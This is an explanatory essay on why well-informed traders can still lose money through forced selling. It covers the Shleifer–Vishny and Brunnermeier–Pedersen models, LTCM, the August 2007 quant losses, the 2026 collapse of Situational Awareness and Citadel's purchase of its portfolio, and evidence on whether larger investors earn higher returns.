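Shleifer and Vishny's "The Limits of Arbitrage" begins with an example in which two exchanges trade identical contracts on German government bonds, at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts up deposits of 6,500 marks. When the prices meet, as they eventually must, the trader makes 5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands another 5,000 immediately. A trader with less than 11,500 marks then has to close the position at a loss, even though holding it until the prices met would have made a profit.

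A trader who runs a fund could ask its investors for more money at this point. But they see only that the fund has lost money, and they don't understand its strategy well enough to know whether the trader was unlucky or incompetent. They can reasonably withdraw their money, even though the trade now offers a larger profit.

In Shleifer and Vishny's three-date model, an asset is worth 1, and its price is certain to reach 1 at the third date. Pessimistic noise traders push the price down at the first date and may push it down further at the second. In their numerical example, professional traders have 0.2 to invest and put it all into the asset at a price of 0.9. The noise traders' pessimism then deepens by 0.1. For every 1% the professionals lose, the money they manage shrinks by 1.2%, through the loss itself and withdrawals. The price falls to 0.764, and the professionals have to sell some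 of the asset just as its expected gain has risen from 11% to 31%.

The outcome changes a great deal with the investors' reaction. Here are the results of the same calculation with other reactions, if the professionals again invest everything at the start:

| Fall in money managed for each 1% loss | Price at the second date | What the professionals do | Gain from buying then and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
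| None, because investors replace all losses | 0.80 | Buy 12.5% more | 25% |
| 1% | 0.77 | Hold | 30% |
| 1.2% | 0.76 | Sell 4% | 31% |
| 2% | 0.72 | Sell 25% | 39% |
| 3% | 0.60 | Sell everything | 67% |

The professionals in this model make no analytical mistake. They know the asset's value and the probability that the price will fall further. They keep some cash back if that probability is above 35%, but if it is lower, they do best by investing everything and accepting the risk of having to sell.

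Real investors may react more slowly than this, and some traders don't need investors' money. Someone with spare cash could buy what the others are selling and stop the price from falling. Shleifer and Vishny reply that traders who know a market well enough to do this have usually invested in it already, while outsiders lack the knowledge and the reputation to raise money for it. They also point out that lenders often demand their money back before investors do. A fund's bosses may also step in if they begin to doubt the trader.

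### Lenders tighten when prices fall

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, study the lenders. A hedge fund borrows much of its money from a *prime broker*, a bank that lends it cash and securities and holds its positions. The lender wants enough margin to cover its loss if the fund cannot pay. In the model, it sets the margin so that there is only about a 1% chance that the price falls further than the margin covers. It estimates this chance from recent price movements.

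This creates two feedback loops. In a *loss spiral*, a falling price reduces the capital of traders who have borrowed, so they sell, which lowers the price again. In a *margin spiral*, the fall makes the asset look riskier, so lenders demand more margin and even traders who have lost nothing may have to sell. During the stock market crash of October 1987, for example, one New York bank raised its margin from 20% to 25% for certain borrowers. This cut the positions such a borrower could hold with $100 of capital from $500 to $400. The margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000 that month.

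Together, the two spirals lower the price by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose each dollar of price decline causes another 30 cents of decline through losses. An initial $1 decline then grows to 1/(1 − 0.3), or $1.43. If rising margins add another 30 cents per dollar, the total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or $2.50.

A small loss can have a large effect. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's example, customers want to sell 30 shares worth $120 each, and traders have $900, just enough to cover the margin on all of them. The price can stay at $120, or it can settle at about $94, where higher margins prevent the traders from buying enough to push it back up. If the traders first lose $150 on something else, only the low-price outcome remains.

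The margin spiral depends on what the lender knows. A lender who knew that a share was worth $120 would ask for less margin when the price fell to $94, because it would probably rise again. Most lenders see only that the price has fallen and ask for more, so a trader who has valued the share correctly may still lose the loan.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund that opened in 1994, and its partners included well-known traders and leading financial economists. It made many convergence trades, which are bets that the prices of two similar securities will move closer together. The price gaps were usually small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. According to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999), the fund returned about 40% after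 fees in both 1995 and 1996 and a little under 20% in 1997.

At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors and kept $4.8 billion, apparently without reducing its positions. On August 17, 1998, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so many of the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow became wider at the same time.

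| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital |
|---|---|
| January 1 | $4.8 billion |
| July 31 | $4.1 billion |
| August 31 | $2.3 billion |
| September 23, implied by the terms of the rescue | $0.4 billion |

At the end of August the fund had more than $125 billion of assets, about 54 times its remaining capital. Its positions were too large to sell quickly. Lenders began to value its collateral at what it might fetch in a forced sale, and by September 21 the fund was two days from a possible default. At a meeting hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks and securities firms then put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund.

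Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that LTCM expected the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages to rise from 2% to 10% in a severe crisis. It had therefore negotiated loans on which the margin stayed fixed for several weeks. But other firms with similar trades faced higher margins. When such firms sell, prices move against everyone who holds the same positions. LTCM still had to provide more collateral as its own losses grew.

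The later earnings of LTCM's positions only partly support the idea that the fund was right and merely ran out of money. The fund made 14.1% between the rescue and the end of June 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long-Term Capital to Repay Banks, Investors*. On about $4 billion of capital, that is roughly $560 million, a decent profit for the rescuers but far less than the roughly $4.4 billion the original owners had lost since January 1998. Federal Reserve History's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that the fund sold most of its remaining positions and returned the last of the rescue money by the end of 1999. Because it was selling as it recovered, nobody can know how much it would have earned by holding everything.

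LTCM also made analytical mistakes. The President's Working Group found that losses in individual markets were far larger than was likely under conventional risk models, and that markets the fund had expected to move independently fell together. With that much leverage, a small error of this kind is enough to make a portfolio fail.

Still, more capital might have saved LTCM. If it had kept the $2.7 billion it returned and held the same positions, the same losses would have left it with about $3.1 billion on September 23 instead of $0.4 billion. Its leverage would have been high, but its lenders might have been calmer and its losses smaller. Returning the money raised the percentage return LTCM could earn in a good year but left it much less able to survive large losses.

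### August 2007

There is much less doubt about the positions of quantitative stock funds. These funds use computer models to buy hundreds of shares that look cheap and short hundreds that look expensive, which should protect them from market-wide moves. In the week of August 6, 2007, many of them had the worst losses in their history. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week.

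Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind and concluded that one or more large funds had probably closed out a similar portfolio very quickly, perhaps because of a margin call or an order to reduce risk. Selling the shares such a portfolio owns lowers their prices, and buying back the shares it has shorted raises theirs, so every fund with similar positions loses on both sides. Those losses then led other funds to cut their positions.

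The strategies rebounded sharply on Friday, August 10. Suppose two funds with the same computer models and forecasts each started with $100 of capital and $400 of positions, and each lost $28 by Thursday. If the original positions then gained $24, a fund that kept them all would finish with $96. A fund that sold half of them on Thursday would gain only $12 and finish with $84.

In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) identified two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on August 1 and another from the market open on August 6 until 1 p.m. They also suggest that market makers withdrew money from August 8, leaving fewer buyers for what the funds were selling. Their simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but was profitable before and after. Pedersen's *When Everyone Runs for the Exit* (2009) compares a similar stock strategy's returns in those two weeks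 with the path predicted by a model in which many traders hold the same position and all try to exit.

This evidence fits forced selling better than a sudden discovery that the models were wrong, because price moves caused by bad news about the shares would not normally reverse within days. But the evidence is indirect, since Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from prices and trades without access to the funds' records. They call their explanation a hypothesis.

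### Riding the technology bubble

A trader who expects other people to keep making a mistake can also join them. De Long and his co-authors suggested in 1990 that traders with short horizons may do better by predicting the crowd than by betting against it.

Many hedge funds seem to have avoided betting against technology shares in the late 1990s, when prices rose more than fivefold in about three years. Betting against them early was dangerous because a short seller could lose everything before prices fell. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, found that hedge funds held large amounts of technology stock, profited from the rise, and avoided much of the fall by cutting their holdings of particular shares before those shares declined.

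This timing suggests that the managers knew the shares were overpriced. A fund that believed in technology companies would probably have kept its shares longer. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found a similar pattern in data on other investors. Hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers during the rise, and when prices turned in March 2000, institutions sold heavily while individuals bought more.

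Part of the managers' skill here was judging other investors. An analyst who correctly valued a technology company at half its market price in 1998 could have lost a lot of money by shorting it, while a manager who shared that valuation but expected the enthusiasm to last could have made money by buying. Riding a bubble is still risky. Brunnermeier and Nagel's finding describes hedge funds as a group in one bubble, and individual funds could still have sold too late.

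### Is forced selling a failure of analysis?

One reply is that a good analyst should foresee forced selling. Margin requirements, crowded positions and nervous investors are facts about the market, so an analysis that ignores them is incomplete. On this view, a trader who values a bond correctly but misjudges whether the loan funding the position will last is wrong about the trade.

The technology bubble supports this reply best, since funds that judged the crowd well avoided bets against the bubble that they might have lost. LTCM's failure supports it in part. Better analysis would have given more weight to the chance that all its trades would lose together, and should have made the partners more reluctant to return $2.7 billion. But LTCM had thought carefully about its loans and still failed, partly because of what other firms did.

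The reply is weakest for August 2007. To predict the rush to sell that week, a fund would have had to know what its rivals owned, how much they had borrowed, and which of them was about to face trouble. Funds keep this information secret. A fund could have known that such a rush was possible without knowing when it would happen.

A trader who knows only that much can still prepare by borrowing less. If the lender's limit is *M* and the trader wants to survive a price fall of *d* without having to sell, the most leverage the trader can start with is

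$$L = \frac{M}{1 - d + Md}$$

With a limit of 4x and a fall of 20%, this gives 2.5x. The fund from the start of this section would hold $250 of shares instead of $400. After the fall it would have $200 of shares and $50 of capital, exactly the 4x limit, and when prices recovered it would have its $100 back. If the lender might also cut the limit to 2x during the fall, the fund can start with only about 1.7x.

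Using less leverage for safety also lowers returns. With an edge of 3% a year, the fund earns 12% on its capital from that edge at 4x leverage, 7.5% at 2.5x and 5% at 1.7x. In a calm year, investors who judge managers by recent returns will prefer the fund that takes the full 4x. The cautious manager may lose clients for years before the lower leverage proves useful, and can be forced out that way too.

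Traders can also arrange more reliable funding in advance. *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, by Hombert and Thesmar, models traders who choose their funding before they start trading. The model predicts that those with stable funding will recover more strongly after bad results, because they can keep positions that others have to sell. Even a good analyst who sees the value of such funding needs an investor to provide it, and may find nobody willing without a long record or a large fortune.

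## What happened to Situational Awareness, Jane Street and Citadel in July 2026?

Leopold Aschenbrenner had little investing experience when he founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024, but within two years he was managing tens of billions of dollars and borrowing heavily to invest more. In July 2026 the fund lost two thirds of its value, and margin calls forced it to sell most of its shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund firm. The shares rose more than 20% the same day. Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion that month but did not need a rescue.

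### A forecast turned into a fund

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until April 2024, when the company fired him over an alleged leak. The Decoder reports that he disputes this account. That year he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* profile that lists several of the essay's predictions as having come true, including spending on AI infrastructure that rivals the American defense budget and trouble for software companies as AI automates their work.

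A correct forecast about AI makes money only if share prices don't already reflect it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought the essay made a case that the world had not come close to "pricing in" what was about to happen. The fund bet on this mispricing by buying shares in companies that supply data centers with electricity, memory chips and computing power, and by shorting software companies.

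For more than a year this worked extremely well. Varun lists the fund's returns, and the last column of the table shows what they would have done to $100:

| Period | Fund's return | Value of $100 invested at the start of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 67% | $167 |
| July–September 2025 | 33% | $222 |
| October–December 2025 | 56% | $346 |
| January–June 2026 | 439% | $1,868 |
| July 2026 | −67% | $616 |

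The 439% is after fees and comes from a letter to investors that the Financial Times reported on July 24. Someone who had invested $100 on July 1 had $33 left at the end of the month.

### Borrowing and concentration

The fund held large stakes in a few companies. According to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026), five companies made up more than 76% of the American shares the fund disclosed at the end of March, and it owned 8.2% of one of them, the data-center company Core Scientific. According to Fortune (2026), these disclosures leave out short positions and foreign shares, so the whole portfolio was larger and may have been more varied. But the fund then bought more of two memory-chip makers, Micron and SanDisk. By the end of June it held about $11 billion of them, roughly a quarter of its capital, according to 李 and 杨's *从“AI股神”抄底的“带血筹码”，Citadel已卖掉80%！* (2026).

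The fund also borrowed heavily from its prime brokers. This was easy while prices were rising because the shares were the collateral for the loans, so each gain let the fund borrow more (Sosnick, 2026, *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation*). CNBC reported leverage of up to 4x. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital, which would be 4x to 5x.

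Neither figure can apply to the whole fund throughout July. At 4x leverage, a 25% fall wipes out the capital, and the fund's main shares fell by more than that. The fund survived because some of its money was in private companies such as Anthropic, and probably also because it sold shares as prices fell and had some hedges.

Still, 4x leverage was far too much for shares like these. If the portfolio's volatility was 60% a year, a modest guess for shares that can halve in a month, 4x would be optimal under the Kelly formula only if the shares were expected to beat the safe interest rate by 144% a year. Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, told The Free Press that the lesson was "You never go full Kelly", but the fund had probably gone well past full Kelly.

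### The last week of July

AI shares fell through July as investors began to doubt that spending on data centers would pay off. The worst day was July 28 in Seoul, when the main Korean index fell 10.8% and the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, another of the fund's large holdings, fell 14.7%, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*. SpotGamma reports that four of the fund's core holdings fell by between 27% and 54% over the month.

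The fund's hedges didn't help much. It held put options, which gain value when a price falls, on Nvidia and a basket of large chip companies, but those shares fell much less than shares in the smaller companies it owned. It had also cut back some of its bets against chip makers in the second quarter. The software shares it had shorted went up, so it lost money on those as well as on the shares it owned.

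As late as July 24, Aschenbrenner was asking investors for new money. Within days the banks were demanding more collateral, and the fund sold assets to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner later compared this to a bank run. He also tried to sell private holdings, including $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic stake, but Roytburg reports that the deal fell through.

The Wall Street Journal also reported that rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and shorted those stocks, expecting the fund to have to sell. The evidence for this is mixed. Hedgeweek cites figures from the data firm S3 showing that the number of shares sold short had risen 98% that year for the data-center company IREN but fallen 10% for SanDisk, a much bigger holding. Because these figures cover the whole year, they could obscure a brief burst of short selling in July.

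Talks with Citadel began on July 29, and the fund also negotiated with a rival firm, Millennium, until well past midnight. Before the American market opened on July 30, Citadel bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value, and the fund used the cash to repay its lenders. Some reports say Citadel bought the entire public portfolio, but *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) specifies that it bought only the part the fund had financed with borrowed money.

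That day Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund was down 67% for the month but still up about 80% for the year. The figures are consistent, since a 439% gain turns $100 into $539 and a 67% loss then leaves $178.

The dollar figures are less consistent. *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money* (Dina, 2026) notes that CNBC and the Journal put the fund's peak at $45 billion and the New York Times at more than $30 billion. About $10 billion remained, so many reports give the loss as $35 billion. But a 67% loss would have reduced $45 billion to about $15 billion, and a fund left with $10 billion after a 67% loss would have started July with about $30 billion. The Micron and SanDisk holdings suggest the higher starting figure. The true loss was probably between $20 billion and $35 billion.

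### What Citadel earned

By mid-afternoon on July 30, every stock SpotGamma tracked among the portfolio's long positions was up 20 to 27%. If the fund had sold shares with a market value of $100 for $90, they would have been worth $120 to $127 a few hours later. Selling too early would have cost the fund at least $30.

The end of the forced selling probably explains most of the jump. Bloom Energy, which had just reported record earnings, rose by 25.6%, while IREN, which had no news, rose by 26.5%. Nvidia rose by only 1.9%. Even Hut 8, which the fund had already sold, gained 22.5%, presumably because other investors had sold anything that resembled the fund's holdings. As in August 2007, such a quick recovery is a sign of forced selling.

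Before the deal, Citadel's flagship Wellington fund was roughly flat for the month. It finished the month up 5.9%, its best monthly return since 2022. That left it up 12% for the year, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026). In roughly the first five trading days after the sale, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 47% and SanDisk rose 33%.

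Reports differ on how much Citadel bought. The Daily Upside says it took most of a $16 billion portfolio, while 李 and 杨 put the deal at just over $4 billion. The smaller figure may be a misreading of an August 21 client letter from Ken Griffin, Citadel's founder. According to 金融界's *精准接盘AI抛售潮？* (2026), the letter says Citadel had removed more than 80% of the portfolio's risk through over 100 large trades worth more than $4 billion. Those trades sold or offset positions Citadel had already bought, so their total value is not the size of the purchase.

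Citadel's returns are also more consistent with the larger figure. If all of the roughly $71 billion it managed had gained 5.5% in those last days, the profit would have been about $3.9 billion. A $16 billion portfolio could have produced that, but a $4 billion one would have had to almost double in value. This is only a rough check, because Citadel's other holdings could have risen too.

Citadel sold the shares without waiting for Aschenbrenner's long-term forecast to come true. Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*, argues that Citadel planned from the start to resell the shares, and notes that they kept rising after it sold. The trade magazine Risk.net named Citadel its *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) for taking on the portfolio and unwinding it at a profit.

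### What Jane Street lost

Jane Street is a market maker that also invests its own money, and July was its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016. Everyone agrees on a loss of about $15 billion, but there are three accounts of its cause:

| Original report | Explanation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Reuters | Exposure to Situational Awareness |
| Bloomberg | Partly the stake in the fund, partly bets on Asian shares |
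| Wall Street Journal | Up to $7 billion on the stake, about $8 billion on other AI-related shares |

Reuters' *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness* (Sen, 2026) cannot be right if the $15 billion refers only to Jane Street's stake in the fund. Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion, and the stake was worth $10 billion at its peak, according to a summary of the Journal's account in eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*. A 67% loss on $10 billion is $6.7 billion, so the Journal's figures fit what is known about the fund. Bloomberg's *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) is compatible with them.

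Jane Street also had hedges. It usually buys put options to protect itself against sudden crashes, but Hedgeweek's *AI sell-off and Situational Awareness exposures* reports that these worked poorly because AI shares fell gradually over the month. So a firm with far more trading experience than Aschenbrenner made a similar mistake about how it would lose money.

Jane Street could afford that mistake. Even after the loss, it had made more than $40 billion in trading revenue by mid-August, more than in all of 2025. That same week it sold $14.6 billion of bonds ($16.4 billion according to the Financial Times), mostly to replace older debt. Big investors were still willing to lend to Jane Street at the end of the month. During that month, JPMorgan had strong reasons to stop lending to Situational Awareness, and it later did.

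Turner Batty, a partner at Jane Street, told staff that the firm had closed a significant portion of the positions that lost money in July. It may therefore have missed some of the rebound too, although it could choose what to sell and when.

### The fund since July

Situational Awareness lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Since it had lost 67% in July, it gained only about 6% over August and September. It had kept its Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $5 billion by November, but no longer owned most of the shares that were recovering.

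The fund started buying public shares again in September, just before another fall. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that on September 30 the fund held over $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian cloud company whose shares fell 58% in October. IREN fell 41% that month. The fund's filing doesn't show whether it kept its SharonAI shares. If it did, it lost about $255 million on them, a small part of its capital.

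In July Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had stopped borrowing. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that by November he was discussing borrowing again with prime brokers and considering raising new money in 2027. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter of more than 160 pages, dated November 24, in which Aschenbrenner predicts even faster progress in AI than before. He also writes that he is hiring a chief risk officer and may borrow again, but at lower levels.

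In August the SEC subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America to find out when the fund had traded and what it had told its lenders about its borrowing. The SEC has accused nobody, and *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) notes that such inquiries can end without any action. No charges had been publicly reported by early December.

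### Did analysis win?

Aschenbrenner's analysis still looks very good when judged by percentage return. At the end of July, his fund was up about 80% for the year, compared with 12% for Wellington. He also published his forecast in 2024, before most of the gains, which makes it harder to dismiss him as one lucky manager picked out in hindsight.

However, the shares the fund held rose and fell together because they all depended on spending on AI, so its breadth under Grinold's rule (the number of independent bets) was not much more than one. Leverage magnified its returns, which also include whatever AI shares in general gained. Nobody has published an estimate of the fund's alpha, and any estimate would be very uncertain because the record is so short.

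In dollars, the fund's investors may have lost money overall. Sosnick says the fund grew from $3 billion to as much as $45 billion within months, with up to $20 billion coming from new investors. If the full $20 billion came in, investors had put in $23 billion, including the original $3 billion, and were left with $10 billion to $15 billion. They would have made money overall only if the new money was less than about $7 billion to $12 billion. Jane Street's results are consistent with this. Its stake was roughly flat for the year while the fund was up about 80%, most likely because Jane Street added money after January.

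Borrowing less would have let the fund keep more of what its analysis earned. Suppose a fund's shares fall by 40% in July and then rise by 24% on the day the forced selling ends, and its lenders allow leverage of up to 4x:

| Leverage at the start | Capital at the start | After the fall | After the rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1x) | $100 | $60 | $74 |
| 1.8x | $100 | $28 | $54 |
| 4x | $100 | Bankrupt | Bankrupt |

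With 1.8x leverage, the fund would have lost more before the rebound than Situational Awareness did, but it could have kept its shares and nearly doubled its remaining capital in a day. It would also have needed investors who stayed calm after a 72% loss. The unleveraged fund would have had a much easier July, but it would have made far less than 439% in the first half of the year.

### Did capital win?

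Citadel's profit is the best evidence for the value of capital. The trade required billions of dollars overnight, which few firms could have supplied. Citadel's money also helped make the trade a good one. Prices were low partly because investors expected the fund to keep selling, and Citadel could end that expectation by buying the shares itself. A small investor who bought the same shares on July 29 would have earned more than 20% the next day, but would have been guessing without knowledge of the sale.

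Citadel needed analysis too, because it had less than a day to price a large portfolio of long and short positions whose values were moving sharply, while bidding against Millennium. The rebound in AI shares was never certain to last, as their fall in October showed, and Citadel avoided that fall by selling quickly. Jane Street's losses in July show that a lot of capital doesn't prevent large losses, though it makes them easier to survive.

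One episode is enough to show that a trader can forecast correctly and still not keep the profits. It doesn't show how often this happens, or what buyers like Citadel earn on average, because newspapers cover the most extreme cases. July 2026 was not unique, since Citadel also took over portfolios from two failing funds, Amaranth in 2006 and Sowood in 2007. But a firm has much more reason to remind its clients of rescues that were profitable than of any that weren't.

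## Does having more capital raise the rate of return?

Citadel could buy Situational Awareness's shares at a discount because it had billions of dollars available overnight. Such chances are rare, so they are weak evidence about whether large investors usually earn more per dollar than small ones.

### What money earns without analysis

An investor who does no analysis can still buy the whole market and wait. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, give American returns after inflation for 1900–2025:

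| | Real return a year | Years to double | What $1 became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 6.6% | 11 | $3,296 |
| Long-term bonds | 1.6% | 44 | $7.50 |
| Treasury bills | 0.5% | 139 | $1.80 |

These figures assume the investor reinvests everything and pays no taxes or fees. They also come from one of the most successful markets in history. From 2000 to 2024, shares worldwide returned only 3.5% a year after inflation, according to UBS, which publishes the yearbook. At that rate, money takes about 20 years to double. Both shares and bonds have lost more than 70% of their real value several times, so passive investors need staying power too.

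An index fund returns the same percentage on $1,000 as on $1 billion, apart from small differences in fees. If rich investors earn more than this, the extra return must come from risk, skill, access to better investments or better terms.

### Do rich people earn higher returns?

The best evidence comes from Norway and Sweden, which taxed wealth and so kept records of what everyone owned. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of all Norwegian taxpayers for 2004–2015. People at the 90th percentile of net worth had an annual return 18 percentage points higher than people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

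Much of that gap comes from debt. People at the 10th percentile owed about $32,000 more than they owned. Suppose someone has $10,000 in the bank earning 1% and owes $40,000 at 5%. They receive $100 in interest a year and pay $2,000, so their return on assets, the measure the study uses, is −19%. For financial wealth alone, meaning deposits, bonds, shares and funds, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 1.6 percentage points.

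Fagereng and his co-authors also found lasting differences in returns between people, typically about 5 percentage points a year, after allowing for wealth, asset mix and exposure to market risk. They argue that risk cannot explain all of this because some people consistently earned more even on insured bank deposits. Financial knowledge may be part of the reason. Banks also often pay higher rates on larger balances, which is a return to capital in the strictest sense.

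Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings*, reached a different conclusion from the complete balance sheets of Swedish households for 2000–2007. They used models of risk to estimate what each household could expect to earn from the assets it held:

| Place in the wealth ranking | Expected yearly return on assets, above the safe rate |
|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 2.2% |
| Top 10% to 5% | 4.9% |
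| Top 1% to 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Top 0.01% | 7.9% |

The rich had higher expected returns mainly because they took more risk. Risky assets made up 21% of the median household's portfolio and 95% of the portfolios of the top 0.01%, according to a summary quoted by Equitable Growth. Bach and his co-authors found no sign that the rich were better at choosing shares or private companies. They found the same for American charitable foundations, where the larger ones earned more because they were more exposed to the stock market.

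The richest Swedes also had much of their money in a few companies. This concentration produced yearly volatility of 27.5% for the top 0.01%, compared with about 6% for households just below the top tenth. Volatility reduces compound growth by half the variance, so concentration alone lowers the growth of the richest households' wealth by about 3.8 percentage points a year. Their expected return after debt was 8.3 percentage points above the safe rate, which leaves about 4.5. Households in the middle had expected returns of 4.5 to 5 points above the safe rate and lost far less to concentration. A typical very rich family's fortune may therefore grow no faster than a middle-class family's, while a few lucky families raise the average.

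The two studies reach different results largely because they measure returns differently. The Norwegian study averages what people actually earned. If yearly returns vary by 20 percentage points, an 11-year average is still uncertain by about 6, so a lucky period for risky assets can look like skill. The Swedish study avoids this by using expected returns, but it assigns the same return to two people who own the same share, even if one of them bought it at a much better time. For private companies, the Norwegian study divides accounting profits by the company's value for tax, while the Swedish study uses the prices of similar listed companies.

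For the very rich, the Swedish explanation seems stronger, since most of their extra return comes from clearly risky assets. The Norwegian deposits show that something besides risk also raises returns, but it adds far less than 18 points.

### University endowments and private deals

The largest university endowments have more than a thousand times as much money as the smallest. They can afford expert staff, and many fund managers want them as clients. *Investment Performance of University Endowments* (2026) compares endowment returns for 2002–2022 with a simple mix of 60% American shares and 40% bonds. The *Sharpe ratio* in the last column measures return per unit of risk by dividing the average return above the safe rate by volatility.

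| | Average yearly return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowments over $1 billion | 8.35% | 11.95% | 0.60 |
| Endowments of $501 million to $1 billion | 7.66% | 11.81% | 0.55 |
| 60/40 index mix | 6.98% | 9.57% | 0.61 |

The largest endowments earned more than the index mix, but not more per unit of risk. Their true Sharpe ratio is probably lower than 0.60, because about half of their money was in alternatives such as private companies, hedge funds and property, and the reported value of assets that rarely trade fluctuates less than their real value. Endowments with less than $500 million earned less than the index mix.

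Whether large endowments have alpha depends on the benchmark. LeCompte's *University Endowment Performance* describes a study by Barber and Wang in which Ivy League endowments had an alpha of 3.2% a year against a benchmark of two asset classes, but only 0.02% against a benchmark of five. So these universities did well almost entirely because of the kinds of assets they held, rather than by picking better investments within each kind. Choosing those kinds of assets may itself have taken skill, and a small college could not always have done the same, because the best private funds turn investors away.

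Access can matter a lot in a single year. In the year to June 2026, Stanford's endowment returned 31.7% and Penn's 27.4% (Institutional Investor, *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*), while Harvard's returned 27.1% (Blonigen and Lee, 2026, *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return*). The median for 712 endowments and foundations was 15.3% (Institutional Investor, *The Performance Gap Between the Best and Worst Endowments Was ‘Astronomical’*).

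The research firm MPI estimates from the pattern of returns that extra exposure to the rocket company SpaceX supplied about half of Stanford's and Penn's returns. By that estimate, they would have made roughly 16% and 14% without it, close to the median. MIT, which has similar connections, made 10.3%. A large endowment gets offered more deals of this kind, but it still has to choose the right ones and be lucky.

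The advantage of size also varies from year to year. Over the ten years to June 2023, endowments above $5 billion returned 9.1% a year and those below $50 million returned 6.5%, according to Inside Higher Ed. But NEPC's *Mega Endowment FY 2025 Returns* (2026) reports that smaller endowments did better in 2023 and 2024 because they held more of the large technology companies that were leading the stock market. The following year, the best and worst size groups differed by only 1.3 percentage points, according to NACUBO and Commonfund's *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*.

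### Money that cannot leave

An endowment has no outside investors who can withdraw. A hedge fund can get some of the same security from a *lock-up*, a contract that bars investors from withdrawing their money for a set period. A listed company has *permanent capital*, because shareholders leave by selling their shares to someone else, which takes no cash from the company. Any of these arrangements would have helped the fund managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model, who had to sell when prices were most attractive to buyers.

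Good borrowing terms also raise the return directly. If a fund with leverage *L* borrows more cheaply than a rival, its return on capital rises by

$$(L-1) \times \text{saving in the interest rate}$$

Large, established borrowers usually get lower interest rates. Borrowing at a rate 1 percentage point lower adds 0.7 points to an investor's annual return on their own capital at 1.7x leverage, and 9 points at 10x. A lower rate can also make a trade worthwhile, since a position that earns 6% is worth financing at 5% but loses money at 7%. Large borrowers can sometimes also negotiate loans that the lender cannot cancel at short notice.

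Stable funding also has drawbacks. It protects bad managers as well as good ones, and investors who give up the right to withdraw their money usually want something in return. Even an endowment has to pay out money. Harvard's supplied $2.6 billion in the year to June 2026, nearly 40% of the university's operating revenue, so Harvard could not easily stop the payments after a bad year.

### Buffett's alpha

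Berkshire Hathaway combines permanent capital, cheap borrowing and Warren Buffett's stock picking. In *Buffett's Alpha*, Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2018) tried to work out how much each contributed to its returns. From late 1976 to early 2017, Berkshire's shares returned an average of 18.6% a year above the risk-free rate, compared with 7.5% for the American stock market. Their Sharpe ratio was 0.79, compared with 0.49 for the market.

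A Sharpe ratio of 0.79 is excellent, but many hedge funds have claimed higher ones over shorter periods. Berkshire became so valuable because it sustained that ratio for four decades and used leverage, which Frazzini and his co-authors estimate at about 1.7x. Berkshire's volatility was 23.5%. The market's Sharpe ratio was 0.49, so an investor who borrowed to buy the whole market until the portfolio was equally volatile would have earned about 0.49 × 23.5%, or 11.5%, above the safe rate. The other 7 points of Berkshire's return above the safe rate must have come from owning something better than the market.

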